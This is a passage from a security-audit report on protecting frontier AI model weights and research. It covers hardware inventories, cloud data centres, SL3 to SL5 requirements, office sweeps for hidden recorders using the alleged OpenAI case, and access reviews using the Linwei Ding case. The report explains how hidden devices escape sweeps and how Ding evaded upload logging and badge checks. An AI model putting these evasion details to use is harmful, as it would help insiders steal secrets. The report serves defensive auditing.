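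Cameras should cover both the fronts and backs of the racks, because many of the sockets are at the back. The inspector asks to see footage of an ordinary hour from several weeks ago. If the site deletes recordings after 30 days but counts its drives only every quarter, the recording of a theft will probably be gone before anyone notices the drive is missing.

Tamper-evident seals are stickers or tags that break visibly when someone opens a case. They are useful only if each has its own number and someone compares the numbers with a list, since otherwise an intruder can put on a new seal. To test this, a manager replaces three seals with others from the same box and sees whether staff report the change at their next routine check.

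### Serial numbers, from delivery to disposal

The company should be able to track each chip and drive from purchase order through delivery, installation and repair to destruction. Suppose the example developer has bought 19,600 AI chips. Its records show 19,180 in machines, 310 in the spares room and 95 returned to the manufacturer, which leaves 15 unexplained. The loss is expensive, but the missing chips are unlikely to contain weights, because a chip's working memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off.

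Storage drives keep their data when unplugged. If the company has bought 2,400 drives and can account for only 2,398, the missing two are a more urgent finding than missing hardware that loses its data without power. A storage system usually spreads a model over many drives, so these two may hold only encrypted fragments, but the company has to show that from its records.

The inspector should compare the serial number on the label with the number that the chip reports electronically, since anyone can print a label. Even the electronic number can be false if someone has altered the chip, so a match doesn't prove that the hardware is genuine. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues ask companies to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to check that the rest of the server cannot read a chip's protected memory and that the chip refuses unauthorised software. Thiergart and colleagues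 also call for critical parts to be physically inspected, using methods such as X-rays, before first use and periodically afterwards.

Researchers have proposed similar checks for governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. According to the paper, countries could do this immediately, given access to the buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that inspectors look for tampered chips and compare their findings with reports of chip use. That comparison would also help a company's own auditor, because a chip that is present but missing from the job records may be doing unauthorised work.

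The inspector matches every drive removed in the past year to a destruction record with the same serial number, and watches staff destroy one batch. Failed drives often have no destruction record, because the manufacturer may want them back under warranty. Some companies erase the encryption key instead of shredding the drive. This works if the drive has only ever held encrypted data and no copy of the key survives, and the inspector needs evidence of both.

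### What to sample and what to count

A full count of a large site can take longer than the whole audit. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, and describes a standard cabinet as holding 32. They would fill about 14,700 cabinets, and an inspector who spent one minute at each would need about 31 working days.

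The example developer has 600 cabinets. Opening one and reading its 32 labels takes about 20 minutes, so reading them all would take the entire 25 days. Software can collect the serial numbers from all the chips in minutes, and the inspector can then open 30 cabinets and check the labels against the collected numbers, which takes ten hours.

Sampling can reveal habits but is likely to miss a single deliberate act. If staff skip the escort on a third of visits, a sample of 20 visit records will almost certainly reveal it. But an inspector who checks the seals on 60 of 600 cabinets has only a one in ten chance of finding the one that somebody opened. She should therefore check every item where one exception could mean a theft, and sample where she is judging how carefully people work.

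| Item | Sample or full count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doors, badges and keys for rooms with weights | Full count | One is enough to get in, and the lists are short |
| Storage drives, including spares and failed ones | Full count | Each keeps its data without power |
| Destruction records | Full count, and watch one batch | A missing record may mean a missing drive |
| AI chips | Full count by software, sample by eye | Reading every label takes too long |
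| Seals on machines that store weights | Full count | A sample would probably miss one broken seal |
| Seals on other machines | Sample | The aim is to see whether staff check them |
| Entry log against recordings | Sample, in both directions | The aim is to find bad habits |
| Escorted visits | Sample, plus interviews | The paperwork shows only part of what happened |
| Cameras | Check that each one works, sample the recordings | Nobody can watch a year of video |

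Auditors cannot detect copied model weights just by counting drives and chips and checking their serial numbers. A thief can copy a model onto their own drive and take it away, leaving all the inventoried hardware in place.

### Buildings that belong to someone else

Much of this inspection assumes that the developer can enter the building, but many weights sit in data centres run by cloud companies. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, is a first step towards federal guidelines for such sites. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft divides responsibility among the operator, the tenants and the model owners, with most emphasis on the operator. The guidance is voluntary for private companies.

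A developer can verify some things without visiting the data centre. It can list the machines that have loaded its weights, check that stored copies are encrypted, and find out whether it or the provider holds the keys. Some chips support remote attestation, in which the chip sends a cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it started with. The developer can also check the provider's records against its own. Whenever one of its machines stops responding for an hour, the provider should have a record of a repair at that time, and any outage without one should be explained.

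The developer mostly relies on the provider's documents for information about doors, guards, cameras, staff checks and the disposal of drives. Zayo, a network and data-centre company, wrote its *Physical and Environmental Protection Standard* for its own sites. The standard has sections on visitors, access audits, keys, maintenance, the removal of equipment and secure disposal, so an auditor could use its contents page as a list of what to request. George Mason University's *Data Center Physical, Environmental & Operational Controls Center Standard* (2025) gives the matching NIST control after each rule. A developer should ask its provider to list the matching NIST controls too, because this makes it much quicker to see which of RAND's SL3 controls the provider covers.

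FedRAMP's guidance includes a control on using the results of outside assessors, so relying on a certificate is a recognised practice. The auditor should mark each result taken from a certificate and check that the certificate covers the buildings where the weights are. SOC 2 reports commonly list safeguards that the customer has to operate itself. If the developer, as the customer, hasn't read that list, no one may be operating those safeguards.

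Even an accurate security certificate may not cover the attackers that a frontier training site faces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats these sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is in one place, and it includes capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats. Passing an audit designed for ordinary business customers is little evidence that a provider can protect against either.

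A contract can give the developer the right to inspect, but the usefulness of that right depends on the details. With 30 days' notice, an inspector will still find a cage with no roof, but probably not the door that staff prop open on hot days. She needs to be able to visit at short notice, see the raw entry log and the recordings, and question subcontractors. The contract also has to make clear what happens when she finds a fault. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven American security regimes and found that they worked less well when any main element, including enforcement, was weak. A developer that cannot get chips anywhere else is unlikely to cancel its contract over a broken camera, so a right to withhold part of the rent until the provider fixes the fault may be more useful than a right to cancel.

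### Whether Anthropic met its own standard

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced that the company was applying its ASL-3 standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and is separate from RAND's SL3. The standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy counted corporate espionage teams among those attackers but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights.

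Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that the company was breaking this promise. Anthropic served customers using weights held in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered its espionage team to take the weights, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could alter the entry logs. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. He also thought Anthropic was unlikely to be able to watch the cameras, obtain trustworthy logs, or even confirm which machines it was being shown.

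Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a 14 May policy update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise said that the update put this threat out of scope. He took "insider" to include people at partner companies, and doubted that those companies had teams for stealing from partners. Habryka objected that on this reading the exclusion covered about 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy was worded differently. He guessed,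 but was not confident, that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

Under Karnofsky's reading, a cloud company technician who can touch a machine but is not authorised to access the weights is not exempt, so Anthropic has to be protected against him. The dispute then became whether Anthropic has that protection, and neither side published evidence.

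Habryka is more convincing about the wording. Few readers would guess that an executive at Google counts as an Anthropic insider, and a promise about security should not depend on a definition that the policy leaves out. On the facts, Habryka is inferring from how data centres usually work, while Clinton offers an assurance that outsiders cannot check. Habryka did not call Anthropic's choice especially reckless. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. If such attempts usually succeeded, this path would rank beside administrator access, the most dangerous area in the example developer's table.

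To settle the matter, an auditor would need a written definition of an insider and, for each partner, the names of everyone authorised to access weights. She would then need a list of the sites that hold weights and of the people who can enter the rooms or log in to the machines there. The dispute is over people who have this access but are not named as authorised.

Next, the auditor would need to test whether an insider could copy the weights. Anthropic could load a machine at a partner's site with random numbers in place of weights, and a technician with normal access could spend a week trying to copy them. The auditor would record how far the technician got and when Anthropic noticed. If the technician failed, that would be fairly good evidence that others acting alone would fail too. It would be much weaker evidence about a team with an executive's support, which might also control the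 cameras and the logs. To address that risk, the auditor would want records that the partner cannot change, such as those from seals and cameras controlled by a third company, and chips designed to resist attacks by someone with physical possession of them.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It therefore still matters whether a partner's technician is in scope.

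### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 ask of a site

The SL3 and SL4 columns below list what an inspector could reasonably expect to find at a site claiming those levels, and the SL5 column summarises the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Part of the site | SL3: gangs and insiders | SL4: standard state operations | SL5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Personal badges, logs and cameras | Guards with a tested response time | Mantraps at every entrance, and two authorised people present at all times |
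| Maintenance staff | An escort and a record of each visit | An escort who understands the work | Constant escort by someone with the highest internal clearance |
| Hardware | Disabled sockets and a full count of drives | Numbered seals and checks on delivered parts | Chips that resist tampering and can erase their data |
| Walls and cables | A locked room or a complete cage | Protected cable routes | A sealed enclosure, normally without windows, and alarmed conduits even for encrypted traffic |
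| Leaking signals | Usually unchecked | A specialist's assessment | Shielded rooms and racks, and no wireless devices |

Much of the SL5 column comes from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies store classified information. The shielded racks have to weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies. The draft also limits how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. Anything large therefore has to travel between sites on encrypted drives, which makes custody of the drives more important at SL5.

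The draft would let the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify the building, whereas a government would accredit a site that holds secrets. Thiergart and colleagues list whether this gives real assurance as an open question. It seems weak for a standard meant to protect against the most capable states, because the person who signs the certificate is also responsible for the building's cost and opening date. An outside inspector should at least countersign the certificate.

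Lead times differ widely between security levels. Most SL3 controls need no new construction, and RAND allows six to twelve months for the whole set. The SL5 draft focuses on work that companies have to plan years ahead. Walls and shielding should go in when the data centre is first built, and chip makers have to add security features before they finalise a design. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives an even shorter target of three to six months, though either target is plausible only for a company that has already built the secure rooms.

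RAND seems more optimistic, saying that companies can build its secure inference sites now with proven technology. But the design assumes fixed software and few visitors, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The SL5 Task Force is also trying to protect training and research, which need much more hardware and many more people.

Supply problems could add to the delay. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report predicting that China will slow deliveries of generators, transformers and other parts. This is a forecast about Chinese intentions, but a developer can prepare for it cheaply by ordering spares early. WilmerHale advises companies to ask where equipment was made before they buy it. A developer that rents its buildings also depends on the landlord's schedule, which limits what it can promise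 in a data-centre security goal like the one Anthropic set in October 2026.

Published prices are hard to find, so a company has to estimate its own costs. Staff time may be a large part of them. If the example developer's site has 40 maintenance visits a day, each lasting an hour and a half, and two cleared people have to be present at each, the visits take 120 staff hours a day, or 15 eight-hour shifts. Thiergart said in 2025 that frontier engineers would not move to the desert to be near the machines, so the SL5 draft allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to connect to the protected network. These offices add to the cost because their rooms have to meet the same building rules as the data centre.

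### Grading inspections by what is inside

Few companies could afford SL5 inspections everywhere, and other industries don't apply their strictest inspections everywhere either. Mitch and colleagues identify two principles behind the regimes they studied, one of which is proportionality, meaning that requirements should match the risk and what a company can manage. In the strictest AI scheme they outline, developers would register their models, a regulator would assign each model to a tier, and inspections would follow.

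Sites that hold secret material base their security partly on how exposed the material is. Under the intelligence rules that the SL5 draft adopts, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if the material is in the open, and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Weights in a running chip's memory are closer to material in the open, while weights on an encrypted drive in a safe are closer to locked material.

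Nuclear inspectors check material more often the faster someone could turn it into a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. An AI developer could similarly count drives every month where it keeps its newest weights, every quarter where it keeps the previous model, and every year where it keeps only old checkpoints.

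The analogy has limits, because a count reveals missing plutonium but not copied weights. Weights also lose value much faster than plutonium, so the company should review each site's grade whenever it releases a model, and raise a site's grade before new weights arrive there.

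## Searching offices for hidden devices

A sweep is a search of rooms for hidden devices that record or transmit. Office sweeps came fifth of six in the example developer's ranking, but that ranking covered only the theft of weights, which a careful company does not keep in its offices. A hidden device there could still capture the research methods and plans that staff discuss or display on screens, and the passwords they type, which may give access to the weights.

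### When the asset is knowledge

A hidden microphone can pick up research ideas, though not terabytes of weights. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even an advance as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A thief with enough chips and engineers can use such an idea in every later model, while stolen weights provide only one model. Sensitive information can also be read from screens. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, cited in the same RAND report, hired testers obtained sensitive information just by looking around in 91 per cent of attempts.

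RAND lists 44 attack vectors against research ideas, 38 of them from its earlier list for weights. Three of the six new ones involve watching or listening: surveillance from outside the building, hidden devices inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. A bugged room may be all an attacker needs to steal ideas, whereas it is usually one step in a much longer operation to steal weights. RAND therefore gives surveillance a high priority when protecting ideas.

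The five security levels for ideas introduce most of their protections for rooms at level 3 and above. Level 3 calls for clear desks, blocked views through windows, disabled ports and occasional dismantling of sensitive equipment to look for hidden parts. Level 4 adds radio sensors, soundproof rooms and a ban on personal devices in secure areas, and level 5 requires rooms built to the standard of American intelligence agencies. None of these measures is a regular sweep. NIST's catalogue includes a control for sweeps, RA-6, but leaves the organisation to decide where and how often to do them.

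Some of RAND's experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought these measures were essential for defending against states. Only 20 experts took part, so this is weak evidence for either view. The dispute matters less for sweeps, which need no construction.

The example developer's team can redo its estimate for the loss of ideas instead of weights. Suppose it puts the yearly chance of losing an important idea through a bugged room at 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for weights. If eight days of work would again remove 40 per cent of the risk, sweeps would reduce that chance by 0.25 percentage points per day of work, more than any area in the original table. The team would have to re-estimate the other areas for ideas too. A review of people might still come first, because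 sweeps wouldn't stop a researcher from talking too freely at a conference.

### What each method finds

A full sweep combines five methods.

| Method | What the team does | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical search | Looks behind, under and inside furniture and fittings, and compares the room with earlier photographs | Anything visible, switched on or not | Devices inside walls or equipment that nobody opens |
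| Radio spectrum analysis | Measures signals in the room and compares them with signals elsewhere | Devices that transmit during the scan | Recorders that only store sound, and transmitters that are silent at the time |
| Detection of electronic components | Sends out a radio signal and listens for the distinctive response of semiconductors | Hidden circuits, even without power | Shielded circuits, and circuits beside legitimate electronics |
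| Thermal imaging | Looks for warm spots with a heat-sensitive camera | Powered devices behind thin surfaces | Devices that are off, use little power or sit beside something warm |
| Checks of phone and network lines | Tests wires for unexpected joins and compares connected devices with the company's list | Taps, and unknown devices on the network | Devices that only draw power or have their own mobile connection |

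A radio scan cannot detect a recorder that stores sound and transmits nothing, however good the equipment. Most other methods also fail if the recorder is plugged into the back of a television, so someone has to look there. The television's own semiconductors and heat mask those of the recorder, and its USB port can power the recorder without connecting it to the network, where monitoring might detect it.

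Even a device that does transmit may be silent during the scan. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not discover until 1952. The device had no power source and worked only while someone outside aimed a radio signal at it. Some modern transmitters switch on only when they detect speech, so the team should play a recorded conversation during the scan. The team can also leave a receiver in the room for several days to catch devices that store sound and send it in short bursts.

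Sweeps are poor at detecting compromised equipment that belongs in the room. RAND cites flaws disclosed in 2018 that could have let an intruder use touch panels common in hotels and conference rooms for covert monitoring. A search team would see an ordinary panel, so the auditor should also check the software and network connections of meeting-room equipment.

An auditor can test the search team by hiding a few recorders with their microphones removed and noting which ones the team finds. She should hide one behind a television and one inside a fitting that takes a screwdriver to open, and a third should transmit a signal.

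### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the evidence.

Prosecutors say the engineer prepared during September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026), he allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where OpenAI's leaders met. From 24 September, someone using a chatbot account linked to his spouse asked about building a continuous recorder, configuring its Wi-Fi, listening live and encrypting its memory card.

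He allegedly installed the device around 28 September. OpenAI's security team found it on 30 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). It was the size of a thumb, folded in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reported that it was found during a security sweep, but other accounts say only that OpenAI's staff found it.

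The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that the room had no camera when the device was hidden there. OpenAI then installed one, which reportedly filmed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, a similar recorder was found with his wallet and identification in a bag left in a different room. Information Age reported that the FBI searched the bag, whereas The Korea Times and Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) report that OpenAI's staff did.

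The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and the charge became public on 13 October. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, not with espionage. The offence carries up to five years in prison. An October court filing, described in NDTV's *US Court Orders Fired Saudi Engineer To Remain In Custody*, left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government or both. His lawyers deny any foreign plot.

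OpenAI said on 13 October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is somewhat reassuring, but it was an early statement, and OpenAI had a reason to reassure its customers. The statement's reliability also depends on how much of any such activity OpenAI's logs would record.

At a hearing on 24 November, a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reported that the court heard investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings. A prosecutor also said that his computer held trade-secret material, although prosecutors had told the court a week earlier that they knew of no evidence that he had stolen trade secrets, spied or acted for a foreign government. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but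 his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

OpenAI's staff could not read the encrypted recorder from the conference room, and it is not publicly known whether the device transmitted anything. The hardware was reportedly a cheap development board, and the questions about Wi-Fi and live listening suggest that its builder at least considered transmission. It is also unclear when the 540 recordings began. If some are older than 28 September, OpenAI found this device quickly but missed earlier recording.

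### Which controls worked

The most important control was simply that somebody looked behind the television within two days. Cameras elsewhere in the office then helped to identify a suspect. They had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, according to The Korea Times, although he was not authorised to use the room. OpenAI says its AI models helped the company understand the device and trace it to an employee.

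The most obvious missing control was a camera covering the room or its door. Anyone who reached behind the television could also get to its USB port. The door apparently did not keep out an employee without permission, though by 5 October OpenAI may have wanted to see who came back. The second recorder was found because of a forgotten bag rather than through any security control.

Cameras and radio scans work well together. Someone who leaves a recorder that doesn't transmit normally has to come back for it, and a camera can film both visits. A transmitter can save its owner the second visit, but a radio scan may detect it.

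A search team that finds a device should say nothing in the room, photograph the device where it is and call the security lead from somewhere else. Removing it immediately may destroy evidence and warn whoever planted it. If the device stays in place, the company can watch the room while it contacts the police.

### How long a device can run

Storage is unlikely to limit how long a recorder can run. At 32 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, a 32-gigabyte card holds about 2,200 hours of sound, or three months of continuous recording. A device plugged into a television doesn't depend on a battery, so it can keep running until someone finds or removes it.

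If someone plants a hidden device at a random time and the next sweep is certain to find it, the device runs on average for half the interval between sweeps. If each sweep has only a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the team misses it once on average, so it runs for an average of one and a half intervals.

| Time between sweeps | Average running time if every sweep succeeds | Average running time if half succeed |
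|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.5 days |

A weekly search that misses half of all devices leaves a device in place for 10.5 days on average, compared with 15 days for a perfect monthly search. This favours frequent, cheap searches. However, the 10.5-day figure is correct only if each search has an independent chance of finding the device, and a guard who never unscrews a wall plate will miss the device behind it every week. The company therefore still needs an occasional full sweep for devices that a quick look cannot reveal.

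The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI case. With monthly sweeps, a device planted at a random time has about a 7 per cent chance of being found within two days, even if the sweeps never miss a device. With weekly sweeps, the chance is 29 per cent. OpenAI may check that room very often, may have had a reason to look, or may have been lucky. An auditor would need the search records to know which, because a lucky find would be no reason to expect the next device to be found as quickly.

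### Choosing the rooms, the dates and the searchers

Auditors should prioritise rooms by what people discuss in them and how easily someone can be alone there. They should start with executive conference rooms and the rooms where staff review research or handle security incidents. Kitchens and corridors can wait, although people talk there too.

Suppose the example developer has 120 meeting rooms, and a full sweep of each takes two specialists half a day, or one person-day. The eight person-days in its table would cover eight rooms. It might be better to check every room, with full sweeps of the five most sensitive and a ten-minute physical search of each of the other 115, including behind any television. The shorter searches would take about 19 hours, bringing the total to roughly seven and a half person-days.

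A company that finds one hidden device should search for others. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, prosecutors say that Alfozan's phone contained photographs of television panels in other OpenAI rooms, and they consider the photographs possible preparation for placing more devices. A company in that position should check every room with similar equipment the same day.

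A weekly physical search and a quarterly full sweep seem a reasonable start for the most sensitive rooms. The company should also sweep them before major meetings and after building work. RAND describes how Australian agents posing as aid workers planted microphones in East Timor's cabinet room in 2004 while renovating government offices.

Sweeps should be unannounced and held at irregular intervals, because an employee who knows or can predict the date can remove a recorder the evening before and put it back afterwards. The organisers should keep the booking off shared calendars and avoid discussing it in the rooms they plan to search. Telling staff that sweeps happen, but not when, may still deter a nervous amateur.

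In-house staff can search often and know what belongs in a room, but few companies have people who can interpret a crowded radio spectrum. Contractors have the equipment and practice, but like other outsiders with access, they need vetting and an escort. For most developers, the sensible split is weekly physical searches by the company's own security staff and quarterly full sweeps by a contractor. Neither group should be the only one to search a room, since a dishonest searcher could leave a device in place.

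### Between sweeps

A camera facing the door is usually better than one facing the table. It shows who enters and when, but doesn't film screens and whiteboards. Footage can leak. In 2021, intruders gained access to video from customers of the security-camera company Verkada. As in the data centre, the company should keep recordings for longer than the interval between checks, which here means full sweeps.

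Staff can switch off or physically block unused USB ports on televisions and conference equipment so that hidden devices cannot draw power from them. A recorder could still run on a battery, but for a shorter time. Numbered seals on wall plates and equipment cases make quick searches more useful.

Sweeping an empty room cannot find devices that people carry in and out, so offices also need rules for personal devices. A phone can record or transmit a meeting using its microphone, storage and radios. For the most sensitive meetings, everyone should leave phones, watches and personal laptops in lockers outside. The auditor can test this rule by comparing the number of people in a meeting with the number of phones in the lockers and asking about any difference.

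### Anthropic's commitment to sweeps

Two years before the OpenAI case, Anthropic publicly committed to begin searching its offices for hidden devices in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a March 2025 story carried by NBC DFW. The policy described sweeps with "advanced detection equipment and techniques". In 2025, the company confirmed that it had set up an executive risk council and an in-house security team, which it had also promised.

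That confirmation did not cover the sweeps, and the story does not include their frequency, the rooms searched or the results. Anthropic may well search its offices often and prefer not to discuss it, since a published schedule would help anyone planning to hide a device. It could still show an auditor the dates, rooms and methods of the past year's sweeps, and publish only the number of sweeps and whether the searchers found the dummy recorders the auditor had hidden.

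## Reviewing the people and accounts with access

An insider often doesn't need a hidden recorder, because the company has already given them a login. The example developer's plan sets aside 25 days to review these logins, with 15 for administrator access to weight storage and 10 for outside evaluators and contractors.

An access review compares what each account can do with what its owner's work requires. The goal is least privilege, which the Frontier Model Forum recommends for software as well as for people. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, advised AI developers to start by listing their proprietary data and who has access to it.

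### Listing every account

The auditor needs a list of every account that can read weights, change them or start training jobs. The example developer has no such list, so the auditor combines the user lists of the weight storage, the cluster, the cloud provider, the build pipeline and the encryption key store. The combined list contains 2,000 access grants, each giving one account one permission on one system. Of the 900 accounts with grants, 620 belong to people, 240 to ordinary programs and 40 to AI agents.

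Some accounts can reach the weights without having been granted access to them. A helpdesk worker who can reset an administrator's password can log in as that administrator, and an engineer who can edit a program that runs every night can use whatever access the program has. For each important grant of access, the auditor therefore asks who could take over the account that holds it and adds those people to the list.

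The auditor should ask some extra questions about AI agents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers report whether their models can run commands or change code, with what privileges, and whether a model can extend its own access. It also recommends reporting how much model-written code goes into production without human review. The auditor should record which employee is responsible for each agent and whether the agent uses that employee's login. If it does, the logs cannot show whether the employee or the agent copied a file, so each agent should have its own account. One agent account may also run hundreds of copies at once, so a count of 40 accounts may understate how many agents have access.

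Delaney and colleagues ask for the approximate number of people with each level of access: querying an internal model, retraining it, and reading its weights. They include access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, and ask for a separate count of people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. They recommend sending this part of the report to regulators confidentially, because a malicious insider could learn from it.

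### Comparing access with need

The logs record when someone last used each grant. Suppose nobody has used 900 of the 2,000 in the past 90 days. The company can remove nearly all of these immediately, keeping the few that exist for emergencies. For each of the other 1,100, a person who knows the work has to name a current task that requires it. Suppose nobody can do so for 350 of them, mostly because people changed teams and kept their old permissions. The company removes those too, which leaves 750 of the 1,100.

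Managers tend to approve access lists without reading them. To test this, the auditor can add access grants for five invented employees to the list and count how many the managers approve. If they approve all five, the auditor can place little trust in their other approvals.

The next step is to reduce standing access, which is permission that stays in force between uses. A researcher with standing access who works with the weights for four hours a week has permission for all 168 hours. If the company instead grants access for each session and then withdraws it, the researcher has permission for about 2 per cent of the week. A thief with the researcher's password could still request a session, so the request should also require a physical security key and, for the weights themselves, a colleague's approval. Suppose the example developer can convert 600 of its 750 remaining grants to per-session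 access. The other 150 belong mostly to programs that run day and night.

At three minutes per access grant, checking all 2,000 takes 100 hours, or half of the 25 days. The auditors spend the rest of the time testing the controls and examining the most important accounts.

### Requiring two people

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that security-critical tasks require two or more administrators to act together. The rule would be unbearable if it covered everything, so the example developer limits it to a few actions:

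- copying weights out of the guarded store
- giving anyone access to that store
- releasing its encryption keys
- switching off its logs
- changing the code of a training run that is under way

To test the two-person approval rule, an engineer attempts each action alone, using dummy data, and should fail. The engineer then tries with two accounts that belong to the same person, and with the emergency account. The auditor also checks whether one administrator can turn the rule off, since that person could then do everything else without a second approval. Finally, the auditor checks the approval records for how quickly people approve requests, because someone who approves 40 a day in under ten seconds each is probably not reading them.

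Requiring a second person's approval is more effective when the system picks that person at random. Suppose the company has 60 administrators and two of them are working together for a rival. If they can choose each other as approvers, the rule does nothing to stop them. If the system picks at random, one has a 1 in 59 chance of getting the other, and a failed attempt will have been seen by another administrator.

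A company might use an AI model as the second approver because it answers at once. This seems reasonable for checking whether a request is complete, but two copies of the same model probably share the same flaws, so neither should approve the other's requests. Delaney and colleagues say that a company that uses models to run some of its controls should assess how capable and trustworthy those models are.

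### Which groups to review first

Administrators of weight storage come first because there are few of them, they can copy everything, and they can change other people's permissions. Of the 40 access paths the example developer traced, 17 pass through these administrators' accounts.

The audit should next cover programs and AI agents that can read weights, then contractors and outside evaluators, because a company's usual process for removing access tends to miss all of them. Researchers who can only query an internal model can be reviewed later because they cannot copy its weights, though they might misuse its answers.

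The auditor can check leavers at any point, and at the example developer she has already found the eleven whose keys still work on the cluster. The company should disable the keys the same day. It should then find out when each key was last used, because use after the owner left may point to a theft.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a private cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The charges therefore concerned the design of training compute, not model weights.

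While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Google logged file transfers, required two-step logins, compared badge scans with the network addresses people logged in from, and automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China. Several of its records could have revealed the theft.

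| Record | What it could have shown | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Log of file transfers | Uploads to one private account for almost a year | Ding pasted the contents into a notes program and uploaded them as new files, which helped him avoid immediate detection |
| Badge scans | His absence from the office in December 2023 | A colleague scanned his badge on three days while he was in China |
| Entrance cameras | The colleague using his badge | Investigators watched the footage only after they had other grounds for suspicion |
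| Declarations of outside work | His role at two Chinese companies | He never told Google |

A thousand files in 346 days is about three a day. An alarm triggered by large transfers would miss that, and so would one that detected only the original documents. A weekly total of everything each employee sends to private accounts would have been more likely to reveal it.

Google did notice another upload on 2 December 2023, to a second private account. Six days later, Ding told an investigator that he had made the upload to keep evidence of his own work and that he did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

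Google could have run the same search on 8 December. By the time it did, Ding had booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. The Justice Department also says he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which would be after he signed the statement. Google's most damaging mistake, judging by the court documents, was accepting his explanation without checking it against records it already had.

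An access review alone would probably not have stopped Ding, since his job entitled him to much of this information, but it might have reduced the number of other people who could do the same. Ding's lawyer told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The indictment, by contrast, describes access to the trade secrets as restricted to staff whose duties related to them. An auditor could settle such a disagreement in an hour by counting the accounts that can open each document.

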